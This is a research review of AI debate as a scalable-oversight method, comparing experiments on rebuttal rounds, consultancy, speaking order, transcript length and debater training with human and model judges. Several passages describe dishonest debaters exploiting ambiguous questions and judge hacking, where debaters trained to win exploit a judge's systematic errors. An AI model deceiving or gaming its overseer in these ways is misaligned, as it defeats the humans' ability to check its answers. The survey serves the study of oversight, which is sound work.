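Carro and colleagues asked for a verdict before the debate and after the third round, but not in between, so we can't tell how much of the 16.3 points in the single-judge experiment came from the openings and how much from the rebuttals. The openings may have contributed 5 points and the rebuttals 11, but it is equally possible that the openings contributed all 16.3, or that they contributed 20 and the rebuttals lost about 4. The consultancy baseline doesn't settle this.

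Asking the judge for an extra verdict after the first round would help, but it would not quite measure the value of a single-turn debate. Michael and colleagues want the length to stay open because debaters who expect a reply may give more reliable openings, which would help the judge even without a rebuttal to read. An experiment could separate this effect from that of reading the later speeches by randomly assigning judges to read a debate that the debaters knew would end after the openings, only the openings of a three-round debate, or a complete three-round debate. If judges did better with the openings of the three-round debate than with the single-turn debate, the prospect of a reply would have improved the openings. If they did better still with the complete debate, the later speeches would also have helped, though perhaps only by adding text.

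Doing this with human debaters would be slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from first pilots to final results. Using models as debaters is much cheaper, but models that haven't been trained to win may write the same opening whether or not the opponent can reply.

### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models, which responded differently from the people. The results below come from models that had no instructions about what to believe.

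| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by a similar amount, but the drop was not significant at the 5% level. It also lost about eight points in consultancy, so persuasive text in general may lower its accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, did much worse after the debate than before it and ended slightly below chance.

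The larger models already knew most of the facts. A judge who starts at 85% accuracy can improve only a little, but can get much worse after hearing a well-argued falsehood. The people had started near 50%, so they had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

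In a more direct test of beliefs, models were instructed to hold a true or a false general view of the topic. With the false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, so the debate seems to have reinforced the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may not measure persuasion. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if they met strong enough reasons, and a model may simply give more weight to one half of that instruction.

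Discussing the debate afterwards did not reliably improve the verdicts either. Human judges' accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after discussion. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time, so discussion mostly moved verdicts towards the majority's answer. Discussion did raise accuracy by six points in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and assigned different personas. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so their results don't show which caused the gain.

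Carro and colleagues also consider whether debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5 to gain much from its arguments, and the small open models may be too weak to assess them. But people gained from the same debates, and the paper presumes that they were further behind the debaters than any of the model judges were. This fits the idea poorly unless human judges differ from models in some other way.

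## Tests with model judges that add or remove rounds

Because debates between language models are cheap to run, researchers can test the same questions with more or fewer rounds. The human studies of longer exchanges did not make this comparison. Three teams have published such comparisons using models, two in 2024 and one in 2026. None found that extra rounds made the judge more accurate.

### Reading questions with a hidden story

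Khan and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, hold three-round debates on hard questions about stories from QuALITY. The judge could not see the stories. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |
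| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so the model judges that saw only a debate still had room to improve. As the debaters became more persuasive, the side with the correct answer gained more than the other side, and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, more persuasive advisors made judges less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues, who built on Khan and colleagues' experiment, report that adding rounds brought no improvement in it. They suggest that judges could already answer the questions after the first round, and that pointing out an opponent's flaws may bring no advantage on this dataset. They also report that judges did better with the debaters' quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had found a small difference in the same direction with human judges in April 2022. If judges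 mostly rely on the quotations, a rebuttal adds little unless it quotes something new.

Khan and colleagues also tried an interactive version, in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. It did no better than ordinary debate, with either human or model judges. This is some evidence against the suggestion from Michael and colleagues' pilots that later rounds help mainly when the judge can steer them. But the debaters in those pilots were people. Khan and colleagues' model debaters may have been too poor at answering questions for the judge's comments to matter, as GPT-4 seems to have been in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

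### Nine tasks and a one-round version

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also works when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were reading tasks with the text hidden from the judge. Five had no hidden text and covered school mathematics (with short programs as candidate answers), formal logic, common misconceptions, general exam questions and graduate-level science. The ninth used college-level questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

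Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but not always more accurate than when working alone. On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the five text tasks without a hidden source, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. If three rounds of debate are barely better than none, the two rebuttal rounds cannot be adding much accuracy, unless the openings lower accuracy and the rebuttals restore it.

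Kenton and colleagues cut the debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on judges' accuracy, but the test could have missed a modest one. If judges were right about 75% of the time and the two versions were independent samples, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points on the five text tasks combined, nine points on the reading tasks and 15 points on the image task. Using the same questions in both versions makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a benefit of one or two points.

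Defending the correct answer also seems to give debaters an advantage before anyone replies. In a separate tournament, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged five debaters of different strengths who wrote only opening arguments. All five were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. So at least some of the advantage that Irving and colleagues expected from refutation exists without it.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not act on it. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in half of these the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked a reading that suited its answer. Further rounds would not obviously have fixed either problem.

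When models discuss a question as a group and then vote, the benefit of extra rounds probably levels off too, because models that already agree have little left to revise. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Huang and colleagues that such discussions do no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. These discussions have no judge, so the result is weak evidence about how much a rebuttal helps a judge.

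### Programs and puzzles in full view

Elasky and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with much stronger models. In its first message, the critic says whether it agrees with the proposer's solution and why. The openings-only version, AB, ends there. Full debate adds two rounds of rebuttal, in which both speak at the same time. The proposer can use these rounds to defend its answer, and the critic can respond.

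Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming tasks with hidden tests from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from a few examples and produce the exact grid that follows from it. In each pair of models, the debater solved more problems alone than the judge did. The gap was widest when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the debater and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. They solved 62.5% and 12.5% of the puzzles, respectively.

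*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each version.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
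| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and puzzles, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 for the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen pairs. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat this figure as more reliable. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs showed no gain, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

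Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. The error rates for the larger Qwen pair imply that the judge accepted about 64% of the wrong programs when it saw only the program, 61% after consultancy, and about 30% with a critique. It rejected only 5% or 6% of the correct programs in every version, so the gain did not come from a general tendency to reject. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with judges much better at detecting the first debater's wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy.

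In mathematics, comparing debate only with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate, because in all three pairs the judge did worse after hearing the consultant defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher in full debate than in consultancy, but did just as well when it saw only the answer. The smaller Qwen pair's judge scored five points lower in full debate than with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pair's judge clearly gained from having a critic.

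### What the rebuttals changed

Adding rebuttals to the critique raised macro-F1 in four rows of the table and lowered it in the other four. On average, macro-F1 fell by less than half a point. The largest change was a five-point drop for the smaller Qwen pair on mathematics.

For code and puzzles, Elasky and colleagues also compared the verdicts problem by problem. They report how many verdicts the rebuttals changed and how much the error rate rose or fell. Since each verdict is either right or wrong, those two figures determine how many mistakes the rebuttals corrected and how many they introduced.

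| Debater / judge | Problems | Same verdict (%) | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 120 | 99.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 119 | 94.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 976 | 96.3 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 982 | 93.6 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 988 | 86.6 | 67 | 65 |

Across the five pairs, rebuttals corrected 123 mistakes and introduced 116. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because a model judge can reach different verdicts on the same transcript.

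This is much stronger evidence than the October 2022 experiment, which had few human judges. For the larger Qwen pair, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer errors with rebuttals to 2.0 points more. For the gpt-oss pair, it runs from 2.7 points fewer to 0.5 points more, so a small benefit remains possible. The Opus pair was tested on only about 120 puzzles, so its results are compatible with a benefit of up to five points.

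However, the critic agreed with the proposer in most of these debates, including about two thirds of the smaller Qwen pair's and 82% of the gpt-oss pair's. For the larger Qwen pair, it disagreed in about 220 of the 976 debates. If all 36 changed verdicts came from those debates, the rebuttals changed about 16% of the contested verdicts, compared with 4% of all verdicts in the table. The changes still did not make the judge more accurate overall.

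The only thing the answerer's rebuttal in ABA can do that a critique cannot is save a correct answer from a mistaken attack. The larger Qwen critic attacked a correct program in only 3.5% of debates, and the critics attacked a correct puzzle solution in less than 2%, so even perfect rebuttals could have saved very few answers. The larger Qwen pair's judge rejected a correct program in 3.4% of debates, with or without rebuttals.

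The smaller Qwen pair is a better test, because its critic attacked correct programs in 10.7% of debates. With rebuttals, wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all debates, but wrongful acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The rebuttals made this judge more willing to accept the proposer's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In one transcript, the critic claimed that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. It had traced the program by hand and left out a line that lowers a counter after each step. The proposer's rebuttal pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated its faulty trace. Unless the judge could follow the program well enough to see that the critic was wrong, the exchange would look like two models contradicting each other.

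Rebuttals are also expensive. With the proposer's answer already stored, the larger Qwen pair cost about 2.1 cents per problem with a critique and 5.9 cents with full debate. The cost rose from 13 to 49 cents for the Gemini pair and from $0.76 to $1.55 for the Opus pair.

### Why one critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues explain both the gains and the missing gains by arguing that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of just repeating them.

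They test the first condition by comparing the macro-F1 of the critic's "agree" and "disagree" decisions with that of the judge when it sees only the answer. The critic was better in the three pairs that gained. In the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, and in the gpt-oss pair it was slightly worse. All of the debater models were better at checking solutions than at finding them, including those in the two pairs where debate did not help, so this more obvious explanation does not account for why only some pairs gained.

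A judge that can assess the answer by itself has less to learn from a critic. Elasky and colleagues took the larger Qwen pair's programming debates and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had played the debaters. The new judge scored 0.801 from the answer alone, up from 0.661, but its score with a critique rose only from 0.846 to 0.847. Full debate's lead over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions as well, the lead shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. Carro and colleagues' model judges likewise gained little from debate when they already knew most of the facts.

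For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and mark whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing a program or deriving a puzzle's rule. The table gives the share of these verdicts in which the judge had done such work.

| Debater / judge | Answer only (%) | Consultancy (%) | Answer and critique (%) | Full debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
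| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

Two programming debates show the difference. In one, the problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add to a given sum. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposed program only ruled out sums below n. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw the program alone, it retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted it. In the debate, the critic stated the correct minimum. The judge rederived it, built a three-node example that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

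In the other debate, the gpt-oss proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic identified this input in its final rebuttal, although it misstated what the program would print. In a table, the judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence. The rebuttal contained the decisive objection but made no difference because the judge did not check it.

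These examples are weaker evidence for the second condition than they seem, because both conditions failed in the same two pairs and the experiment cannot separate them. A judge that simply copied the critic would improve by exactly the difference between their scores. In the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge or no better at all, so copying would have brought little or no gain. The first condition is therefore enough to explain why debate did not help these judges.

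Copying would also fit the pairs that did gain, since their judges ended up within three points of the critic's own score. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to verify the solution. They report that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is due to difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But a judge that checked every claim well would presumably not follow the critic's mistakes so often.

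The high verification rates do not rule this out. They come only from correct verdicts, and a judge can trace a program at length and still let the critic decide where to look and what to conclude. The ratings also come from a single model reviewer, and no human checked them. They do not track accuracy very well. In the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs, adding rebuttals to the critique roughly doubled the share of verdicts in which the judge did its own verification, without a clear gain in accuracy. Elasky and colleagues note that these judges make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do check. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict either made no difference or reduced their accuracy.

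If judges mostly adopt the critic's view, that would explain why rebuttals change so little. The critic states its position in its first message and the rules do not let it change sides later, so a rebuttal could then matter only by persuading the judge to overrule the critic. Judges who cannot check the dispute have no good way to know when to do that.

The rebuttals may even have given one judge more chances to make mistakes. Elasky and colleagues looked at programming debates in which the judge for the larger Qwen pair accepted a correct program after the critique but rejected it after the full debate, although both debaters considered it correct. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors. In one case it described a bug that the previous line of code prevented. Its instructions to be sceptical and work through an example may have encouraged this. With simpler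 instructions, the small disadvantage of full debate disappeared, and both versions scored 0.847.

### Objections to the format and the metric

Michael, who led the 2023 human experiments, raised two objections in the comments on the June post. The first is that macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge accepts fewer answers. Consultancy tends to make judges accept more answers, so debate could score higher even if neither judge could tell right answers from wrong ones.

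Elasky and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their paper and tested how much it mattered. On the programming tasks, the larger Qwen pair's judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with these rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but the observed difference was 14 points. They also calculated Youden's J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is zero for any random judge. By this measure, debate was significantly better than consultancy in all five combinations of task and models where it had raised macro-F1.

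Plain accuracy also rose, but by less. The gain over consultancy was about 11 percentage points for both puzzle pairs and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. In mathematics it was 5.0 points for the gpt-oss pair and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair. So the objection affects how large debate's advantage is more than whether it exists. It hardly affects the result on rebuttals, because the counts of corrected and introduced mistakes do not depend on macro-F1.

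Michael's other objection is that a critic who may agree is not an adversary. He called the set-up "a scaffolded grader" and argued that research on scalable oversight should test debaters who are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial, but they prefer it because a proposer who picks its own answer can be compared fairly with a consultant who does the same. They plan to train models in both this format and the ordinary one, where one side's win is the other's loss. Under their proposed rewards, one side would win and the other lose when proposer and critic disagree, neither would be rewarded when both are right, and both would be penalised when they agree on a wrong answer.

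This objection matters more for rebuttals than for the critique. A critic who can agree has little reason to attack a correct answer, and in these experiments it seldom did. A critic who must attack would raise a false objection to every correct answer, and the proposer's reply might then be the judge's main protection against it. The experiment shows that rebuttals add little after a mostly honest critique, but not whether the same holds after a misleading one. Kenton and colleagues' one-round test did use opposed debaters, but it was less sensitive and its models were weaker.

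Another commenter pointed out that each judge came from the same family of models as its debaters. This may make the arguments easier for the judge to follow, but the judge may also share the debaters' blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and planned to pair judges and debaters from different families.

All of these debaters followed instructions and had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to such debaters. Speeches that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training, for example by giving the models more varied arguments to learn from. Kenton and colleagues call their result on rounds "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, but add that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what their opponent has just said.

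## Speaking order and length: separating rebuttal from other changes

The experiments that added or removed rounds also changed how much the judge had to read. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, each speech could be up to 150 words, so a one-round debate had at most 300 words and a three-round debate had at most 900. If judges had done better with the longer version, rebuttal would have been one of several possible reasons.

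Extra rounds can add new evidence as well as rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues told debaters they would earn points for new arguments and, on the reading tasks, told them to keep adding passages. Length can also persuade by itself. The online workers in the April 2022 study favoured longer arguments whether or not those arguments were right. This matters less when both sides have the same limit, but in ABA the answerer speaks twice and the critic once.

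Who speaks last may also matter. A judge who favours the most recent speaker will accept more answers, right or wrong, in ABA, where the answerer speaks last, than in AB. Elasky and colleagues' smallest judge accepted more right and wrong answers when the debate continued past the critique, although in their format both sides speak in the final round.

Length can also hide the benefit of rebuttal. Suppose rebuttals would correct five verdicts in a hundred, but a transcript three times as long makes the judge get five others wrong by overlooking a decisive point. The measured effect is then zero. When extra rounds bring no improvement, the result therefore reflects the combined effect of rebuttal and length. This is still useful for deciding whether to add rounds, since doing so adds both, but it doesn't show that rebuttal itself has no benefit.

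### Two arguments about five aspects

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), an economics paper, models debates of a fixed length and varies who speaks and when. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. Each of five aspects of the question supports one outcome or the other, and the right outcome is the one that most of them support. Two debaters, one for each outcome, know all five aspects, but the listener can hear only two arguments in total. Each argument must truthfully reveal one aspect that supports the speaker's side.

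In one example, Glazer and Rubinstein consider a dispute about which of two television channels is better, with an expert's report for each weekday. Let Ada defend one channel and Ben the other. Each of the five reports favors one channel, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. The listener chooses a rule in advance for which arguments will win, and Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest cases.

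| Who presents the two arguments | Fewest possible mistakes (of 32) |
|---|---|
| One debater presents both | 4 |
| Each debater presents one, simultaneously | 5 |
| Each debater presents one, in sequence | 3 |

Suppose only Ada speaks. If any two favourable reports are enough, she wins wrongly in the ten cases where she has exactly two. The listener does better by demanding either two favourable reports from among Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or favourable reports from both Thursday and Friday. Anyone with three favourable reports must have two in the same group, so Ada never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly in only four cases, when her only favourable reports are from Monday and Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday.

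With simultaneous speeches, one of the best rules puts the days in a circle, so that Friday is next to Monday, and lets Ben win if he names a day next to Ada's. If Ada has Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, she names Tuesday and cannot lose. If she has only Monday and Tuesday, she ought to lose, but Ben has to guess which day she will name. He must name Friday to beat Monday or Wednesday to beat Tuesday, so he guesses right half the time. The verdict depends on a guess like this in ten cases, so the expected number of mistakes is five.

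If Ben hears Ada first, he no longer has to guess. The listener can then use this rule:

| Ada cites | Ben wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Ada wins when she should lose if she has only the Monday and Tuesday reports, or only the Wednesday and Thursday reports. If she has only the Monday, Wednesday and Friday reports, she should win but loses, because Ben has an answer to each report. The verdict is right in the other 29 cases.

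Under this rule, the force of a reply depends on what it answers. Suppose Ada cites Monday and Ben answers with Thursday. Ben needed Tuesday to win, so his failure to cite it shows that Tuesday favours Ada. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, a debater without a winning reply cites his first favourable day, so Wednesday must favour Ada as well. That gives her at least three reports, so she deserves to win. If Ben answers with Wednesday instead, the probability that Ada is right is 75%, and if he answers with Tuesday it is 20%. A listener who only counted reports would see a tie in each case. The reports are equally good evidence about the channels, and the probabilities differ only because of what Ben could have cited and didn't.

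So no ranking of the days by strength can reproduce the rule. Ada wins if she cites Monday and Ben answers with Wednesday, and she also wins if she cites Wednesday and he answers with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has some pair of arguments like this.

They also asked students which reply they would choose. When the opponent had cited Tuesday, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer with Wednesday rather than Thursday. In a debate about education in capital cities, half of 38 students chose Manila as the best answer to Bangkok, although Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels were equally relevant. When the opponent had cited Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Because these students were choosing replies rather than judging debates, the survey doesn't show that listeners draw the right conclusion from a distant reply.

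The advantage of speaking in sequence also depends on the listener following an odd-looking table. With that table, the listener makes two fewer mistakes in 32 cases than with simultaneous speeches, a gain of about six percentage points if all cases are equally likely. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a rule that people could state in ordinary language, under which the second speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. A listener using this rule makes seven mistakes, six of them against the first speaker. With a single speaker who has to present two cities from the same group, the listener makes only four. So a listener with a simple rule may do better with one advocate than with an argument and a reply.

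Nobody can lie in this model, so Ben's reply never exposes a false statement, but Glazer and Rubinstein briefly describe a version in which it can. Ada names three days that she claims are in her favour, and Ben wins if he can show that one of them is not. This procedure makes no mistakes, although the listener checks only one report. It has the same form as AB, and it works for the same reason as cross-examination in the formal theory. In this model, refuting a claim is more useful than offering a counterexample.

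### The advantage of speaking second

Debaters in an experiment may gain from speaking second even if the judge infers nothing from their choice of reply, because nobody can answer their last speech. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested for this advantage in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. Four language models debated in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words for each side, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. Each of the six pairs held 290 sequential debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker should win between 44% and 56% of a pair's debates, allowing for chance. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more often than that.

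Part of the second speaker's advantage may come from how the debaters got their sides. One model chose a position after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, and its opponent had to defend the other position. The choosers often abandoned their own view to suit the described judge. But the actual judge was told to be objective and did not have those opinions, and models were generally more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the chooser also spoke first, the second speaker would often have had the easier side. The side clearly mattered, since the judge favoured the same answer in 86% of the sequential debates about a given question, whichever models were debating.

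Kenton and colleagues compared sequential with simultaneous turns in 2024 and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. They concluded that the asymmetry between first and second speakers is unimportant, but average accuracy is a poor way to detect it. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with simultaneous turns. With sequential turns, they might be right 85% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 65% when the honest debater speaks first. If both orders are equally common, average accuracy is still 75%. So the 2024 result does not contradict Carro and colleagues'. It suggests that speaking second does not help honest debaters much more than dishonest ones.

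The debaters' instructions may also have weakened the second speaker's advantage. The published prompt instructs debaters to make an opening argument in the first round, list the biggest flaws in the opponent's case in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. If the same prompts applied to sequential debates, the second debater could see the first opening but was not told to attack it until the second round.

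Judges can also favour a speech because of where it appears in the transcript. Kenton and colleagues found that their model judges often did this, and more so in debate than in the other protocols. The turns were simultaneous, so neither side had an extra chance to reply. If the second speaker wins 60% of sequential debates, position in the transcript may therefore explain some of those wins. Running every debate in both orders did not significantly change accuracy or remove the bias, so they recommend randomising the order.

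Group discussions seem to favour the first speaker instead. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), one stronger and two weaker models discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. On questions where the two sides began with different answers and the group ended with one of the two, the stronger model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy over all questions was 68.8% when it spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

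This result probably does not carry over to debates with a judge. In a group discussion, the speakers also vote, so an early answer can win over the models that speak after it, but in a debate with assigned sides, the opponent has to disagree whatever the first speaker says. When Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable, it regained about 10 of the 21 points of influence it had lost by speaking last, which is consistent with this explanation. They also cite another 2026 study in which the models wrote their views independently, only the order of presentation varied, and the later views had more influence.

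Simultaneous turns avoid most of these problems. Both debaters have the same information in every round, and neither debater's last speech gets a reply. Experimenters can also check for position bias by showing the judge the same speeches in the opposite order. In a sequential debate, reversing the order would put replies before the speeches they answer.

The drawback of simultaneous turns is that the opening speeches can't respond to each other. In a three-round debate, four of the six speeches can answer the opponent if turns are simultaneous, compared with five if they are sequential. The difference matters most in short debates, because any rebuttal between simultaneous speakers requires a second round, which brings back the differences in length. The alternative is to use sequential turns and choose the first speaker at random. This is fair on average, but each verdict may still depend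 on the order, which adds noise if the verdicts are used as training rewards.

### Equal words, with and without a reply

An experiment could isolate rebuttal by giving each debater the same number of words and varying only how they may use them. With 300 words per side, there would be three versions:

| Version | First speech | Second speech |
|---|---|---|
| Long opening | 300 words | None |
| Blind second speech | 150 words | 150 words, written without seeing the opponent's opening |
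| Rebuttal | 150 words | 150 words, written after reading the opponent's opening |

Both sides would write simultaneously in every round, so neither would get the last word. The second and third versions could share the same openings if the debaters wrote them before learning which version they were in. The two versions would then differ only in whether debaters had read the opponent's opening before writing their second speech. The limit on quotations should also be the same, but debaters should be free to choose quotations that answer the opponent, since that is part of rebuttal.

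The blind version is necessary because a model that reasons privately before each speech gets to think twice, and may notice something it missed the first time. Suppose judges are right in 66% of debates with one 150-word opening per side, 70% with the long opening, 73% with a blind second speech and 77% with a rebuttal. Of the 11 percentage points between the first and last formats, four come from the additional words, three from writing in two stages, and four from reading the opponent. Comparing only those two formats would make all 11 points look like the effect of rebuttal.

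Such an experiment is practical with model judges. If the blind speech and the rebuttal led to different verdicts on one question in ten, about 870 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of three percentage points. Elasky and colleagues' programming set was larger. With human judges who each read only one version and are right about 75% of the time, detecting the same gain would take around 3,300 verdicts per version.

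*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) comes closest in structure. It runs several protocols over the same two rounds. In one, speakers see what others have said in the current round; in another, they see only the previous round; in a third, they do not interact. Comparing the second with the third is close to comparing a rebuttal with a blind second speech. But the study measures the quality of the discussion, which a model rates on a five-point scale, not whether a judge reaches the right verdict.

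*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) controls length instead. It allows at most 960 tokens per question for a single answer, a vote among three answers, or a whole debate including the moderator's verdict, but the protocols used different amounts of this allowance. Within debates, the rebuttals used about 85% of their share and the closing speeches about 15% of theirs. The paper also has no comparison debate without replies, so it tests whether debate is a good use of a fixed token allowance, not what rebuttals add to debate.

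Among the experiments that score a judge's verdicts, the October 2022 study has one of the better controls, because it removes the effect of new quotations, though not of the extra words. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of one round with three removes neither effect. In their 2026 training experiments, each step from A to AB to ABA also lengthens the transcript and lets the other side speak last.

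## Experiments that optimise the debaters to win

In the tests described so far, model judges did about equally well with and without rebuttals, but those debaters had not learned from the judge's verdicts. Training a debater to win makes any argument that persuades the judge more common, whether or not it is true. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. Rebuttals may improve the judge's accuracy much more when the critic has learned to hack the judge than when it is untrained.

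In Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, the larger Qwen critic attacked a correct program only 3.5% of the time. Suppose such an attack fools the judge 40% of the time if nobody answers it, and 10% of the time if the answerer can reply. Rebuttals would then stop the judge from rejecting about one correct answer per hundred debates, an effect too small for most experiments to detect. If training taught the critic to attack every answer, and 70% of the answers were correct, rebuttals would prevent 21 such errors per hundred debates.

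Rebuttals can also affect training without changing any verdict. If the reward is the share of eight judgments that favour a debater, a reply that raises the count from five to seven gets a higher reward, even though the majority already favoured that debater. A critic also gets less reward for false objections if the answerer can expose them, so training may make such objections less common. However, training also rewards the answerer for rebuttals that successfully defend a wrong answer, so an extra speech will not necessarily help.

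### Early training with one speech and with two

In late 2023, Anthropic reported training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset before a judge who could not read them. In its earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough to debate over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote a single opening without seeing the other's, and tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance.

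Anthropic trained the debaters by rewarding whichever speech won, and trained the judge on the correct answers at the same time. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The improvement seems to come from training the judge, since stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

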